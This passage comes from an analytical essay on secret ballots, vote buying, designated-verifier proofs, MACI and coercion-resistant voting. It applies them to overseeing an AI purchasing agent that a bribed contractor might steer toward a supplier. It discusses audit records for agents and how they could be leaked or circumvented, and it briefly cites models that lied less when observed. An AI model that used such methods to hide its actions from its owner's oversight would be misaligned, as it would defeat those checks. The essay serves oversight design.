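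Baland and Robinson compared the parliamentary elections of 1957 and 1965 in 246 of Chile's 295 municipalities. The right-wing parties, which the landowners traditionally supported, lost 30.3 percentage points where inquilinos were more common than in the median municipality, and 16.2 points elsewhere. In the province of Colchagua, their vote share fell from 70.2% to 22.5%. In 1957, the right's vote share was about 6 points higher in municipalities where the proportion of inquilinos was one standard deviation higher. By 1965, this relationship had disappeared.

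The number of registered voters also grew in those eight years, and the new Christian Democratic party was winning rural support. Comparing municipalities accounts for changes that affected the whole country equally, but not for changes that affected the estates more. The estimates are weaker, and sometimes not statistically significant, when the analysis allows each province to follow its own trend. In 1961, the first parliamentary election after the reform, the effect was smaller and not consistently significant.

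A delayed effect would make sense if workers needed time to believe that their landlord could no longer see their votes. The field experiment in *Do Perceptions of Ballot Secrecy Influence Turnout?* found that such doubts persist even in the United States, where ballots have long been secret. Before the 2010 general election, the researchers sent registered voters letters explaining how the law protected their privacy. The letters raised turnout among people with no record of having voted, but did not appear to affect those who had voted before. Similarly, a contractor who wrongly believes that a supplier can see the agent's decisions may still give in to a threat, so the hospital group should tell the contractor what suppliers can't see.

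Land prices give some idea of what control over votes was worth. Baland and Robinson collected monthly prices from August 1956 to December 1960. Before the reform, land cost more in provinces where inquilinos were a large part of the workforce, and afterwards its price there fell sharply. They estimate that political control accounted for 25% of the value of land before 1958. The abstract Bellemare quotes in *Land and Politics* gives a fall of about 26% in areas where these ties between landlords and workers predominated. Some of the fall may have occurred because buyers expected freer rural voting to lead to land reform. Even so, being able to observe a vote seems to have been worth a lot to those who could punish the voter.

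Baland and Robinson caution that Chile had a stronger central state than other Latin American countries and could therefore enforce its reform. Elsewhere, landlords and local bosses may have kept their control after the ballot became secret.

### Paying voters to stay at home

A secret ballot hides how people vote, but not whether they turn up. Bribers in New York appear to have taken advantage of this. *Turnout and Rural Corruption* (Cox and Kousser, 1981) examined the state's turnout from 1870 to 1916 and systematically analysed newspaper stories about its elections. After the state introduced the secret ballot around 1890, newspapers reported less vote buying and more payments to people for staying away from the polls.

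Persuading a rival's supporter to switch sides changes the margin by two votes, while keeping that person at home changes it by only one. A party should therefore pay no more than about half as much for an absence as for a switched vote. But a party worker outside the polling station can see who doesn't come, so a party that can't check how people voted can reasonably prefer to pay for absences.

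The fall in turnout is weak evidence of such payments, because other reforms came at about the same time. *Vote buying in nineteenth century US elections* lists voter registration and women's suffrage among the possible causes of lower participation, and cautions that researchers turn too readily to the period's colourful stories of corruption. *Reevaluating the Vote Market Hypothesis* argues that the design of the new ballots mattered more than their secrecy. It finds a significant decline in turnout in elections for state governors from 1870 to 1910 in states whose new ballots grouped candidates by office. Such ballots may have discouraged people who read poorly or wanted to vote for a whole party. Cox and Kousser themselves conclude that neither changes in the rules nor in political behaviour fully explain the decline. The newspaper reports are more direct evidence of payments, but they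 depend on what editors heard about and chose to print.

If suppliers adapt as the New York parties seem to have done, hiding how the purchasing agent ranks offers will encourage them to pay for acts they can still see. For example, a supplier could pay the contractor to leave a rival off the list of invited bidders. If the hospital group publishes that list, the supplier can check that the rival is missing. The group should therefore audit its invitations as carefully as its rankings, or stop telling bidders who else has been invited.

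### Enforcing deals with partial evidence

Some ballots were secret only in name. In France before 1913, according to an account that Baland and Robinson quote, ballot papers often differed slightly in thickness, colour or size. These differences let election officials work out how someone had voted and tell local notables, who were often the voter's landlord or employer. In imperial Germany, candidates or their agents supplied the ballots, and a poor man often couldn't get one for any candidate but the squire's.

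Ancient Rome had similar concerns. Ferejohn's *Secret Votes and Secret Talk* (2010) describes a law of 119 BC that narrowed the bridge to the voting urn so that voters had to cross in single file. Cicero suggested a compromise that would let people vote in secret but show their ballots to the aristocrats to win favour. Ferejohn points out that refusing to show a ballot would also reveal something, so voters would have little real secrecy.

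A buyer can also enforce a deal without seeing any ballots. The political scientist Susan Stokes studied party brokers in Argentina, who infer how people voted from personal acquaintance and repeated contact. A broker who knows a family well may guess from their conversation whether they kept their side of the deal, and can stop helping them if it seems they didn't. These guesses needn't be very accurate for the trade to survive. If a broker judges 80% of loyal voters to be loyal, but also believes 40% of those who cheat, the earlier formula implies that the party can expect to pay twice what the vote costs the voter. Perfect proof would halve that payment.

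Another political scientist, Miguel Rueda, found that vote buyers in Colombia can use the results from small polling stations to enforce deals collectively. To see why size matters, suppose a party promises a broker a fee for winning over 40 voters, and that every voter otherwise has a 30% chance of supporting the party. At a station with 100 voters, the party can expect 58 votes if the broker delivers and 30 if the broker does nothing, so it can almost always tell which happened.

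At a station with 5,000 voters, the expected total is 1,528 with a hard-working broker and 1,500 with an idle one, but chance typically moves the count by about 32 votes. If the party pays whenever the count exceeds the midpoint, it will pay a hard-working broker about two times in three and an idle one about one time in three. To make the work worthwhile, the party then has to pay double the broker's cost on average, while at the small station it pays almost no more than that cost. The party can't tell from the count at either station which of the 40 voters cheated, so it has to reward or punish the broker or the whole group.

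The hospital group may unintentionally give suppliers similar evidence. If, after each order, it tells every bidder how all the offers scored, a supplier can see whether the agent marked down its rival as agreed. The supplier would learn much less from average scores for a whole year across all the group's hospitals, but honest suppliers would then find it harder to learn why they lost or to notice unfair treatment.

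### The case for open voting

John Stuart Mill supported the secret ballot when he was younger but turned against it around 1860. He wrote that thirty years earlier the main danger had been coercion by landlords, employers and customers. He now thought voters' own selfishness was the greater danger, and that secrecy would free them from shame and responsibility. He believed citizens had a duty to vote for the public good, just as jurors have a duty to give an honest verdict. The comparison is awkward because juries deliberate in private. Evidence from Chile a century later also suggests that coercion remained a serious problem in some places.

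Brennan and Pettit, in *Unveiling the Vote*, defend a modern version of Mill's argument. In a large electorate, one vote almost never decides the result, so a voter loses little by voting on a whim or out of spite. But people want others to think well of them, so if friends and colleagues could find out how they voted, they would have a reason to choose a side they could defend in conversation.

Brennan and Pettit propose that several people vote at the same time, perhaps by entering a different booth for each candidate, and that nobody keep a record of individual votes. Those present would see how each person voted, but voters would have no proof to show anyone else. Brennan and Pettit would not let voters choose secrecy, partly because those who wanted to avoid defending their vote would be the most likely to choose it.

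They argue that bribery needn't become a serious problem, since a party would have to buy a great many votes and each would be worth very little to it. Employers and landlords who punished people for their votes would face the law, public scandal, and opposition from unions and tenants' associations. Brennan and Pettit are less confident about gangs that create a general climate of fear. They accept that places where such intimidation can't be stopped probably need the secret ballot, and give Northern Ireland as an example. (They were writing in 1990.)

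The argument about the cost of bribery is not entirely convincing. Voters may sell their votes cheaply if they know that their votes almost never matter. In Chile, parties also didn't have to bargain with every voter, because they could buy votes in bulk from landlords. And a buyer needs no official record if a foreman can watch from near the booths. Even if the argument is right, it gives a hospital group little reassurance, since one large pump order can be worth a substantial bribe and the supplier may have to pay only one contractor.

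Morton and Ou, in *Public Voting and Prosocial Behavior*, tested whether voting in public makes voters less selfish. Each group had six type A voters and four type B voters, who could pay $2 to vote for party A or party B, or abstain for free. One ballot, drawn at random, decided the election. If party A won, type A voters received $25 each and type B voters received $5. If party B won, everyone received $20 in one version, while in another, type A voters received $18 and type B voters received $23. In both versions, a party B win gave the group more money in total and divided it more equally, but left the type A majority worse off.

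In the second version, type A voters chose party B 38% of the time when the others could see their choices, compared with about 12% when voting was secret. Type B voters abstained 3% of the time instead of 42%. Together, these changes reduced party A's estimated chance of winning from 53% to 26%. In the first version, type A voters chose party B 6% of the time under either system, and party A's chance of winning barely changed. The drop of 27 percentage points therefore comes from only one of the two versions. Oddly, visibility had the larger effect in the version where generosity cost more.

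In a further experiment, participants tried both systems and then chose between them. Type A voters chose public voting a third of the time, even though their side was likely to lose money by it. Some of them may simply have picked the system that had brought them more wins so far.

Morton and Ou deliberately excluded bribery and intimidation. Participants didn't know each other and couldn't communicate during the experiment. The results therefore suggest what visibility might achieve when nobody is trying to buy votes, which corresponds to a fall in unbribed deviations in the decision rule. They can't show whether that benefit would outweigh additional bribery. It is also unclear whether concern for reputation affects a contractor or an AI model in the same way, though some models in Zeng and Rudzicz's tests lied less when an observer could check the record.

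### Voters and delegates

Like a legislator, and unlike a citizen who votes, a purchasing agent has to answer to someone for its choices. Mill thought voting was a public duty, but even he left each voter to judge what the public good required. The agent has less freedom than most legislators because the hospital group gives it specific instructions.

Ferejohn describes how secret voting deprives an organisation of credible explanations for its decisions. More than once, he attended faculty meetings where colleagues praised a job candidate and raised few important objections, then rejected her in a secret ballot. Nobody had to explain the decision, and no one's explanation would have been credible, because the others couldn't check how that person had voted. An AI purchasing agent's report of why it rejected an offer has the same weakness.

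Ferejohn notes that legislatures almost always make their final votes public and reserve secrecy for the committees and party meetings that prepare proposals. Constituents can then at least see whether their representative voted for a law. But the preparatory stage can matter more than the final vote, because it determines which proposals the legislature considers.

Legislators don't always vote publicly. According to Morton and Ou, members of the US Congress often use secret ballots for committee assignments and some leadership decisions. The Italian parliament used secret ballots extensively until 1988, and the European Parliament allows them if at least a fifth of its members ask. One argument for secret ballots is that they protect legislators from party leaders who might punish them. But they also prevent constituents from finding out how their representatives voted.

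Secret voting may work best when politicians face public scrutiny. In *Media, Secret Ballot, and Democratization in the US*, Fergusson, Riaño and Song compared areas with different levels of newspaper readership before and after the secret ballot was introduced. Where newspapers had many readers, attachment to parties weakened after the reform and support for dominant parties fell. A secret ballot makes it safe to vote against a powerful party, but voters still need to know enough about the party to want to oppose it.

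### Whether recorded votes help lobbyists

In theory, lobbyists could gain a great deal from seeing how legislators vote. In Dal Bó's example of the three neighbours, a developer who could see every vote bought the decision for pennies. Evidence from real legislatures is much less clear.

In the early 1970s, after progressive groups pressed for the change, the US Congress opened many of the committee sessions in which members revise bills. Ferejohn observes that organised interests seem to have been the main visitors, while members moved important discussions to private offices and telephone calls. This suggests that access may help lobbyists more than ordinary constituents, who rarely have time to attend. However, it doesn't show that lobbyists used what they saw to enforce deals.

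Campaign contributions offer a less direct test. Most votes in Congress are on the public record, so donors can usually check whether a legislator voted as they wished. But by 2002, only about one in four studies had supported the popular idea that contributions buy votes. Donors may instead give to politicians who already agree with them. Legislators' final terms offer a way to separate the two explanations, because contributions tend to dry up then. Legislators should vote differently in those terms if money had been buying their votes, but not if they already agreed with their donors.

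These studies suggest that a public record doesn't automatically create a market for votes. But lawful contributions are a poor guide to secret bribes, because a donor can't openly make payment conditional on a vote. The studies also can't show what would happen if Congress hid its votes. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar decisions made with and without a public record, perhaps in the Italian parliament before and after 1988.

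Even if recorded votes help lobbyists, a legislature has little choice but to publish them, because a representative may have hundreds of thousands of constituents, and lobbyists can read any record that all of those constituents can read. A hospital group is a single organisation, so its auditors could, in principle, receive a record that nobody else sees. The fact that legislatures accept this risk is therefore a good argument for giving the group evidence of what its agent did, but a weak one for letting suppliers see it too.

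## Proofs that only the legitimate principal can check

The hospital group might get better oversight without helping bribers if its auditors could check a proof that convinced nobody else. In the running example, where ordinary detection catches 60% of deviations, the price of a bribe depends on who can check the proof.

| Who can check the proof | Price if the proof covers the act | Price if it doesn't |
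|---|---|---|
| Nobody, because there is no proof | 180 | 180 |
| Anyone, including the supplier | 100 | 60 |
| Only the hospital group | 300 | 180 |

In the last row, the supplier still has to judge by whether the order arrives. If only the legitimate principal can check the proof, it is better than no proof for the acts it covers and no worse for the rest. Most of the relevant cryptography was designed for elections and private messages, so applying it to a purchasing agent is largely an inference.

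### A proof the reader could have forged

Encrypting a signed record controls who can read it, but anyone who can read it can also pass it on. During the 2016 US presidential election, attackers published the emails of John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's campaign. Gunn, Vieitez Parra and Asokan (2018) explain in *The Undeniable Truth* that people could authenticate many of the emails by checking signatures that mail servers had attached. Servers add these signatures to fight spam, but the signatures also let the public verify the leak without trusting the leakers.

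*Designated Verifier Proofs and Their Applications* (Jakobsson, Sako and Impagliazzo, 1996) avoids this by changing what the prover proves. Suppose Alice wants to convince Bob, and only Bob, that a statement is true. She proves that either the statement is true or she knows Bob's secret key. Bob knows that he didn't make the proof and that nobody else has his key, so he concludes that the statement is true. If he shows the proof to Cindy, she has no reason to believe the statement, because Bob could have used his key to make such a proof even if the statement were false.

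The method relies on a *trapdoor commitment*. An ordinary commitment is like a sealed envelope, in that the sender fixes a value now and can't change it before revealing it later. With a trapdoor commitment, the holder of one secret key can change it. Let Bob's secret key be *x* and his public key *y* = *g*^*x*, calculated modulo a large prime. To commit to a number *w*, Alice picks a random *r* and publishes

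*c* = *g*^*w* · *y*^*r* = *g*^(*w* + *xr*).

Alice can't find another pair of numbers that gives the same *c*, but Bob can. He picks any *w′* and solves *w′* + *xr′* = *w* + *xr* for *r′*. With toy numbers, if *x* is 5 and exponents wrap around at 11, the pairs (3, 4) and (7, 1) both give *g*^1, so Bob can open *c* to show either 3 or 7.

A proof then takes three steps:

1. Alice commits to a random *w* with Bob's public key and fixes the other random values that her proof needs.
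2. She computes a hash *h* of all these values. The sum *h* + *w* is the challenge, which works like an exam question that she can reliably answer only if her statement is true.
3. She sends Bob her answer with *w* and *r*, and he checks that everything fits.

Alice has to fix *w* before she knows *h*, so she can't choose an easy challenge. Bob can pick a challenge and an answer that fit each other, compute *h*, and then open the commitment to whatever *w* makes the sum equal that challenge. Cindy can't tell his forgery from a real proof.

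The hospital group may want an independent arbitrator to be able to check a proof too, as a safeguard against extortion by an auditor. Jakobsson and colleagues allow for several readers by combining the readers' public keys, so that forging a proof requires all of their secret keys. The group and the arbitrator would each be convinced, since each would know that it hadn't helped forge the proof. An outsider would in theory suspect them of forging it together, but a supplier may find it hard to believe that an arbitrator would do that.

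### When the contractor passes the proof on

Designated-verifier proofs stop the recipient from using them to convince others. But in the hospital example, the contractor is the party most likely to show a proof to the supplier, and it is on the prover's side. If the contractor makes the proofs, it can make another one for the supplier. Protected hardware or the group's own ordering system therefore has to make them, and only for the group's key.

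Even then, the contractor might copy a proof on its way to the hospital group and show it to the supplier. The supplier would know that the group could have forged the proof and that the contractor couldn't. The supplier would have little reason to suspect the group of helping a contractor cheat a briber, so it would probably believe the proof.

Jakobsson and colleagues consider a related case, in which everyone trusts Bob never to forge anything. They encrypt the proof so that only Bob can read it and outsiders can't tell it from random data. The hardware could likewise encrypt the proof before the contractor sees it. Alternatively, the group could give the contractor forged proofs on request and keep a list of them so that the contractor couldn't submit one as real. The supplier couldn't tell the forgeries from real proofs, so any proof the contractor showed it would be worthless as evidence.

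The problem is simpler in elections because the voter, who might sell the evidence, is also its intended reader. A voter who holds the key can forge a proof for the vote buyer without anyone's help.

### Receipt-freeness and coercion resistance

A voting system has *receipt-freeness* if voters can't prove to anyone else how they voted, even if they want to. Finogina, Herranz and Rønne, in *Expanding the Toolbox*, define this more precisely for the moment of voting. For every way a voter can vote for candidate A and produce evidence of it, there must be a way to vote for candidate B and produce evidence that a vote buyer can't distinguish from the evidence for A.

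Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson (2005), in *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections*, argue that this isn't enough, because a coercer can make demands of a voter that don't depend on seeing how she votes. The coercer can order her to submit a random ballot, which on average hurts the popular candidate in her district. The coercer can also order her to stay at home, or demand her secret key and vote in her place.

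These demands have rough equivalents in purchasing. A supplier whose pumps rarely win on merit would gain if the contractor chose at random among the admissible offers. A supplier that wants to delay a rival's sale could demand that the agent place no order this month. And if the contractor hands over its login, the supplier can run the agent itself, so it needs no proof.

*Coercion resistance* covers all of these demands. Juels and colleagues define it through a game in which the coercer picks a target, and a hidden coin toss decides whether she hands over her real voting key and doesn't vote, or hands over a fake key and votes as she wishes. The coercer can try to vote with the key, then sees the published ballots and the result, and guesses whether the key was real. The system is coercion-resistant if the coercer guesses at most negligibly better than someone who sees only the final totals.

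*Coercion-Resistance and Receipt-Freeness in Electronic Voting* (Delaune, Kremer and Ryan, 2006) distinguishes the two properties by when the voter cooperates with the coercer. Receipt-freeness assumes that the two have no contact during the vote and that the voter hands over evidence later. Coercion resistance assumes that the voter may cooperate with the coercer while voting.

In the system that Juels and colleagues propose, each ballot contains an encrypted credential, and the authorities compare it with a list of valid ones without learning whose it is. A coerced voter can hand over a fake credential and vote later with the real one. This requires that she

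- receives the real credential without interference, perhaps by post,
- can vote anonymously at some point,
- isn't watched all the time, and
- can rely on most of the counting authorities to be honest.

The authorities' work grows with the square of the number of voters, so Juels and colleagues consider the system practical only for small elections.

No system can hide what the result reveals. If a coercer knows that exactly 100 other people will vote, a total of 101 reveals that its target voted too. Secrecy therefore depends on the coercer's uncertainty about everyone else. Suppliers can learn more from the purchasing agent's results, since each order goes to a named supplier. Restricted proof can hide how the agent ranked the offers, but a supplier will always know whether it received the order.

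### MACI

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a simpler system in *Minimal anti-collusion infrastructure* (MACI). It is for votes held on a blockchain, where everyone can read the record and voters can easily prove to a briber how they voted.

Each voter registers a public key, and a coordinator publishes its own. Voters post messages that only the coordinator can decrypt. Each message either casts a vote or changes the voter's key. The voter must sign it with their current key. The coordinator processes the messages in order and ignores any with the wrong signature. Afterwards the coordinator publishes the result with a zero-knowledge proof that the result follows from the posted messages.

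*A Technical Introduction to MACI 1.0* (Charbonnet) shows how a voter can cheat a briber. Bob signs up with key 1, then sends a message that votes for option A and changes his key to key 2. When a briber asks him to vote for option B, Bob sends a vote for B signed with key 1 and shows the briber the decrypted message. Bob really sent this message, but the coordinator ignores it because key 1 is no longer valid. The briber can't tell whether Bob had already changed his key.

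Bob could also sell the key itself. But he and the buyer could then both try to replace it, and Buterin estimates that the buyer would do so first only half the time. Buterin also has each voter pay a deposit that anyone with the voter's key can take.

The coordinator can read every vote and tell a briber which ones counted. PSE's *Welcome to MACI*, the project's documentation, acknowledges that MACI resists collusion only if the coordinator is honest. But a dishonest coordinator can't change or leave out votes, because the published proof would fail. According to Charbonnet, the worst it can do to the count is refuse to publish a result. The system also relies on each legitimate member controlling one key.

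A commenter on Buterin's proposal pointed out that the first person to post a message can prove that no key change came before it, and so can sell that vote. Buterin suggested that voting software could change everyone's key automatically at the start. Another commenter proposed removing the coordinator by having voters reveal their keys after the election, but Buterin replied that a patient briber would wait until then.

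The hospital group could act as the coordinator for its purchasing agent. The contractor would send encrypted instructions to a system that the group runs. The contractor could show the supplier an instruction to favour the supplier's pumps, but the supplier wouldn't know whether an earlier message had invalidated it. A dishonest contractor could sell invalid instructions to several suppliers, which would soon make them reluctant to pay. The group could still read the instructions that the agent followed.

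An auditor with access to the records could use a proof like MACI's public proof of the count to show the group's board that all 50 orders in a quarter met the rules, without revealing any of the orders. But the group shouldn't publish the exact number of compliant orders. If it fell to 49 in the quarter when the supplier bribed the contractor for a forbidden order, the supplier could infer that the contractor had followed through.

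### Receipts signed by the services an agent uses

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes restricted records for AI agents. The agent's owner, here the hospital group, gives the agent an access token that contains the owner's public key. When the agent uses an outside service, the service writes a receipt with the type of action, the time, whether the action succeeded, and hashes of what the agent sent and received. The service encrypts the receipt with the owner's key, signs it with its own key, and posts it to a public log. The owner later finds the receipt using a hash of the token, checks the signature and decrypts the receipt.

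These proofs take little storage or computing time. In tests of Figuera's protocol, called Sello, a receipt was 467 bytes and took about 0.45 milliseconds of processor time to create. An owner could check 100,000 of them in about 32 seconds. These times exclude sending receipts to a real public log.

The receipts would help the hospital group detect some kinds of cheating. Suppose a rival quotes 372,000 euros and the contractor changes this to 402,000 in its records. The rival's quoting system has already signed a hash of the real quote, so the altered one won't match. But the receipts wouldn't reveal that the agent had lowered the quality rating of the rival's pumps, because no outside service sees that step.

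Figuera acknowledges several other limits. An agent that acts without contacting any service leaves no receipts. A log can omit some receipts even if those it returns are valid. A service can collude with the contractor and sign false receipts, which is a particular concern here because the bribing supplier runs one of the services. Services have little reason to issue receipts, so Figuera puts current adoption at zero.

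Figuera assumes that an attacker may control the agent and its operator but doesn't have the owner's secret key. Figuera doesn't discuss an owner or employee who wants to show receipts to a briber, so readers have to infer from the design whether someone could still show a receipt to the supplier.

The agent and the contractor can't decrypt the receipts, but they have the token, so they can find the receipts in the log and point the supplier to them. Each receipt's unencrypted part identifies the service that signed it. If the supplier had paid the contractor to leave a rival out, it could check whether the rival's system had signed anything for that token. Finding nothing would be only weak evidence that the rival was left out, because the log might be incomplete, the rival might not issue receipts, or the agent might have used another token.

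An employee of the hospital group who holds the secret key could give it to the supplier, which could then decrypt the receipts in the log and verify the services' signatures itself. The employee might also be able to prove what a single receipt contains without giving up the key. The service that signed a receipt already knows what it contains and could sign another copy for anyone. Sello therefore restricts who can read a receipt, but a receipt can convince anyone who does read it.

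Services could avoid this by replacing their signatures with designated-verifier proofs. The group would then lose evidence it could use in court, unless it included a court-appointed expert among the designated readers. Figuera suggests a similar extension that would also let a regulator decrypt the receipts, although each additional reader is another person a supplier could bribe.

### Ways around the restriction

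The supplier could watch the agent at work. A commenter on Buterin's proposal noted that a briber could pay voters to put a camera behind them. Buterin replied that MACI is still very useful if it stops bribery carried out entirely online, and that a watched voter could vote from another computer. A contractor could quite easily give a supplier's engineer remote access to its servers, though it could also show the engineer a staged run. If the ranking happens on the hospital group's own system, out of the contractor's sight, the engineer could see much less of the agent's work.

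Messaging apps such as Signal let a recipient verify who sent a message but not prove it to others, since the recipient could have forged it. *Circumventing Cryptographic Deniability with Remote Attestation* (Gunn et al., 2019) describes how protected hardware can defeat this protection. If the recipient runs the app inside such hardware, the hardware can attest that the program received the message and didn't forge it, so nobody has to watch the recipient. According to Asokan's talk on this work, the attack applies to any purely software-based protocol that authenticates the sender. The researchers also designed defences, and the Secure Systems Group at Aalto University says those that use protected hardware can stop the attack completely.

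Someone at the hospital group who reads the proofs could use the same method to convince a supplier that a designated-verifier proof is genuine. The contractor could also run its own copy of the agent in protected hardware and give the supplier an attestation of what the copy did, however the group restricts official proofs. The group would therefore have to control where the agent runs as well as who reads the proofs.

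Finogina and colleagues extend this concern to other tools, including blockchains and encryption that nobody can undo before a set time. A coercer can use these tools to enforce instructions without watching voters continuously, and a voter who wants to sell a vote can use them to produce a receipt. Some of the attacks work on systems that experts had considered receipt-free or coercion-resistant, so Finogina and colleagues propose new definitions in which the coercer has access to these tools.

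Restricting a proof to one reader also depends on who really controls that reader's key. A designated-verifier proof fails to convince outsiders only because the intended reader could have forged it. Jakobsson and colleagues note that if Bob, the intended reader, creates his key with an outsider, Cindy, and each keeps part of it, Bob can't forge a proof alone, so Cindy can believe the proofs he receives. They suggest requiring Bob to show that he knows his whole key when he registers it, while he can't communicate with anyone else.

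Protected hardware makes such a check less reliable. It can hold a key and use it only under conditions someone else has set, so the nominal owner can answer questions about the key without being free to use it. Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018) warned that trusted hardware would make vote buying on blockchains more powerful. A DAO is an organisation whose members make decisions by voting on a blockchain, and a "Dark DAO" is a hidden scheme for corrupting such votes. In *Liquefaction* (2024), Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues built a wallet platform that undermines the usual assumption that one person or organisation controls each key. Buterin had already listed keys held in trusted hardware among the problems that MACI doesn't solve.

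One response is to require proof that the holder of a key has full control of it and isn't bound by hidden conditions. Kelkar, Babel and colleagues (2023) call this complete knowledge in *Complete Knowledge*, and they built a working prototype. The hospital group could ask for such a proof from anyone who reads its agent's records, or have several employees create the keys together on its own equipment.

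Finally, a supplier may believe evidence that the contractor could have forged. Leiken and Park make this point about courts, which have always had to use other factors to judge forgeable evidence. A supplier that has known the contractor for years may likewise accept a screenshot if it fits everything else the supplier knows. Restricted proof protects least against such long-standing partners, though they also gain the least from proof.

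### When the supplier bribes the key-holder

Suppose an employee at the hospital group can decrypt the records. For an uncovered act, the supplier pays the contractor 180 if it can't see the evidence and 60 if it can, so it would pay the employee up to 120 to see it. The evidence is worth even more when the supplier can hardly see the favour itself. In the earlier example of scoring a rival's pump slightly low, with a detection chance of 0.1, the price was 180 without proof and would be 10 with it, so the supplier would pay the employee up to 170.

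The employee probably risks less than the contractor. If a leak would cost the employee 100 and the group discovers 30% of leaks, a payment of 30 is enough. The supplier then gets the uncovered favour for 90 in total, half what it would pay if there were no proof. Restricting the proof has only moved part of the bribe to the employee and left the group worse off than with no proof, apart from any unbribed deviations the proof catches.

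An employee who alone checks the proofs can also ignore a missing one. The contractor's expected penalty for a covered act then falls from 100 back to 60. If the employee also shows the supplier that the contractor delivered, the price falls from 300 to 60, so the supplier could pay the employee up to 240 for both services.

The group can make the employee harder to bribe in several ways:

- It can split the key so that any three of five employees must cooperate to read a record. If each wants 50, a look costs 150, which is more than it is worth for the uncovered order, and any of them might report the offer.
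- It can change the key regularly. One key that opens 50 records could be worth up to 6,000 to a supplier that bribes the contractor on every order.
- It can use designated-verifier proofs, so that the employee can sell forgeries as easily as real ones. The supplier would then have to trust the employee's word, and the contractor could pay the employee to lie.

Restricted proof therefore works best when the key-holders are independent of the contractor, would lose more by leaking the evidence than it is worth to any supplier, and work where suppliers can't watch them. It works poorly if the contractor chooses or pays the auditor who holds the key, as plants in Gujarat did before the experiment, or if one junior employee can read the records of very large orders.

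The group can also limit the damage from a corrupt key-holder as MACI does, by separating the power to read records from the power to falsify results. If the ordering system automatically rejects any order without a valid proof, a bribed employee can still leak evidence but can't let a covered deviation through. The supplier then has to look for a deviation that the proof doesn't cover.
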